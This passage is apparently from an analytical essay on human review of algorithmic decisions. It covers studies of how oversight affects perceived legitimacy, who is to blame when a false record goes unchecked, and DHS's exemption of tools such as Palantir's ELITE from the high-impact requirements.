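If the fault is also in the records she uses, though, Green's pessimism applies in full.

In Grimon and Mills's randomised trial, children had fewer injuries when child-protection teams could see a score. This is close to the kind of evidence Green asks for, and it suggests that some agencies could meet his condition. An agency that trusts its staff would do better to run a similar trial than to argue about experiments on students.

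A second reply is that no model can take account of everyone's circumstances. Green agrees, and would therefore keep algorithms out of many decisions. But he doubts that officials can still give circumstances their proper weight after seeing a score. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk scores led judges, law students and others to give risk more weight relative to other factors.

An official can consider a person's circumstances and still not discover that his record is false. Suppose a housing officer reads that an applicant was once evicted for not paying his rent. She notes that he had small children and had just lost his job, and she offers him a flat if he can find a guarantor. Her decision is humane, but the man who was evicted was someone else with the same name, so the applicant should never have needed a guarantor. She would have found this out by asking him about the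 eviction.

The third reply, which doesn't depend on accuracy, is that people have a right to a human decision. CCR Voices summarises the legal scholar Yuval Shany's argument for such a right. He holds that the reasons for it, including due process, equality and dignity, are closely related to the reasons for other human rights. The European Union's 2022 declaration on digital rights includes a commitment of this kind. On this view, someone who may lose her home is owed a person who can listen and respond to her, even if a computer would make fewer mistakes.

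Green's experiments can't refute this, because they are about accuracy. He doubts that a general right to a human decision is wise, but he accepts that ethical judgements about individuals need people. However, the right gives an agency no reason to use a poor algorithm, because the agency could respect the right just as well by letting staff decide without one.

A human decision may do little on its own to protect people from false records. CCR Voices describes how the authorities prosecuted British postmasters for fraud because of errors in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Many were convicted and some went to jail. The Post Office and Fujitsu, which built the system, deliberately concealed its faults, according to the post. People decided to prosecute and convict, so a right to a human decision would not have saved the postmasters. They needed the evidence that Horizon was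 unreliable and a court willing to doubt its figures.

### What affected people think

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 21 people who let out property to holidaymakers and might be affected by a system that Amsterdam had planned for finding illegal lets. Nineteen judged how capable the system would be partly by how much humans were involved. Eight thought that civil servants could correct its errors. Four brought up the quality of the input data, including one who said "databases can be outdated" and wanted somebody to check.

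The researchers then ran an experiment with 223 people recruited online. Each participant read one version of a similar scenario, in which either an AI system decided alone or a civil servant evaluated its output and decided. The system used either probabilities or fixed rules, and its data came from either a public registry or cameras. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity from −3 to 3.

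Participants rated ability, benevolence and integrity higher when a civil servant decided, although the researchers had not planned the test for integrity in advance. Benevolence rose from −1.68 to −0.49, so people still saw little goodwill. Participants also rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale, and perceived ability and integrity seemed to account for this. Some earlier studies found no such benefit. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that this is because the human in those studies only supervised the AI rather than making the decision.

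Neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a significant effect on perceived integrity by itself. An unplanned analysis suggested that the combination might matter (p = 0.04). But "data provenance" in this study meant only whether the data came from a registry or from cameras, which is mostly a question of privacy. Nobody told participants that the registry was wrong or out of date, so the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to bad data. Participants also weren't told how many errors the civil servant caught, and they seem to have assumed that he was good at catching them.

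Waldman and Martin's *Governing algorithmic decisions* reports a 2022 survey experiment in which 294 American online workers rated the legitimacy of algorithmic decisions on a scale from −100 to 100. Each person read 30 short descriptions of decisions, on matters from potholes to parole, with stated error rates between 10% and 50%. Another 305 people rated similar decisions made by humans.

Having a professional oversee the algorithm raised its legitimacy by 11 points, compared with only telling citizens that a computer made the decision. Each increase of ten percentage points in the error rate lowered legitimacy by about 11 points, so oversight made up for a rise in errors from, say, 20% to 30%. The benefit of oversight was largest for parole, at 19 points, and too small to be statistically significant for potholes.

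This supports Green's claim that oversight can make a flawed tool look acceptable. However, the descriptions gave the error rate before mentioning the overseer, so some participants may have assumed the overseer would reduce the errors. They had no evidence for that assumption, which is the one Green objects to.

Waldman and Martin found that using people's general browsing data, instead of data collected for the decision, lowered algorithms' scores by about 8 points and human decision-makers' scores by about 23. This contradicts the statement in their introduction that the source of the data makes no difference. People apparently care whether data are relevant, but neither experiment tested whether they care about the accuracy of an individual record.

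### Who is to blame for a record nobody checked

Philosophers since Aristotle have commonly held that people deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight have a similar basis. Under these conditions, a hotline worker is not to blame if they had no way to know that a conviction belonged to another man. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what someone should have known, because ignorance is a poor excuse if they could easily have found out.

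If instead the convicted man's date of birth is on the worker's screen and the caller has just said that the father is twenty years younger, the worker should notice the mismatch. But if checking the date would take a twenty-minute phone call and thirty other calls are waiting, she has no realistic chance to check. Whether she is to blame then depends mainly on whether anything looked wrong. The Detroit officers had less of an excuse, because they could compare the match with the man in front of them.

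Other people had more knowledge of the false conviction, or more power to prevent it:

| Person | What he or she could find out | What he or she could change |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk at the court | Which entries have no date of birth | The entries |
| County data staff | That the software matches convictions by name alone | The matching rule, or a warning beside uncertain matches |
| Manager who adopts the score | How often matches are wrong, by ordering a check | Whether workers see the score, and how long they have to check it |
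| Hotline worker | What the caller and the screen tell her | The decision on this call |

The worker is the easiest to blame because her name is on the decision, but she has the least knowledge and control. Green would not excuse staff completely, but he would hold them less accountable if the agency should not have used the algorithm, or if nobody could reasonably expect them to oversee it.

The court may identify cases by number and have no need for dates of birth, so its records are good enough for its own work. It isn't careless just because the county later uses them to score families. But once the court knows about this use, it should tell the county which entries are incomplete, and the county should ask before building anything on them. If the county could have discovered the problem by checking a hundred files, not knowing about it is no excuse.

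An error needs a remedy even if nobody deserves blame for it. The worker should report the error and explain what she relied on. The county should correct the record and make up for any loss, because it chose to run the system and benefits from it. Otherwise the worker, the county and the court could each tell the family that the mistake was understandable, and the family could be left without a remedy.

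### Human review at the US Department of Homeland Security

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has cited human involvement as a reason to exempt some of its tools from stricter rules. Under a White House budget office memo of April 2025, an AI system is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the requirements for such systems include testing before use, monitoring, staff training and a way to appeal. In the department's January 2026 inventory, FedScoop counted 51 active uses listed as high-impact and 108 as not. Another 46 were of types the memo presumes to be high-impact, but the department had decided they were not.

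One of the 46 is ELITE, which Palantir developed for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites reporting based on internal ICE documents, which describe a tool that maps possible targets for deportation, compiles a file on each person, and gives a confidence score for the person's current address. DHS describes the output as "normalized address data" and says that it isn't supposed to be a principal basis for legally significant decisions. In its inventory, the department similarly defends its border surveillance towers, saying that their AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item" it was trained to detect.

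The department's position is reasonable for some tools. Software that looks up an address doesn't tell an officer whom to arrest, and the officer may have other evidence. The department had also moved an airport screening system up to high-impact by July. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in February that the inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

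Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls the department's defence a fallacy, arguing that nobody can review an AI system's output without being influenced by it. That goes further than the evidence, since Douglas County's teams mostly kept to their decisions after seeing a score. She argues more convincingly that the towers' alerts determine where border agents go, because agents can't watch the whole border. Much also depends on what "a principal basis" means. Just Security, discussing an earlier rule with the same wording, interprets the phrase as any important factor in a decision, not necessarily the main one. On that reading, an address that officers act on could easily qualify.

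Suppose ELITE gives 80% confidence that a man lives in a flat, but he moved out in the spring. An officer reviewing the entry on a screen sees the same old address that the software used. The officer could learn of the move by asking the landlord, or only at the door, after frightening the family who live there now. Human review protects that family only if it includes an independent check before the officers set out. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues note that the public has no information on ELITE's accuracy, its safeguards for human review or the training of its users. They also cite evidence, including sworn testimony, that ICE uses ELITE to find "target rich" areas. An officer choosing a neighbourhood may not check any single address first.

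Outsiders have few other ways to find out. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment of ELITE. In July, the department downgraded a tool for verifying travellers' identities without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier disclosures about managing the risks. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have not met even the minimal standards set by the Trump administration.

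The classification creates the loophole that Green warned about. DHS says that ELITE's output is not a principal basis for decisions, so the tool is exempt from the testing and monitoring required of high-impact systems. But that testing could show whether officers check the addresses before going to them. ICE's "Hurricane Score", which rated people's risk of absconding from one to five, counted as high-impact until ICE retired it. ELITE's confidence score does not, although a wrong address can send officers to people who were never in the file.
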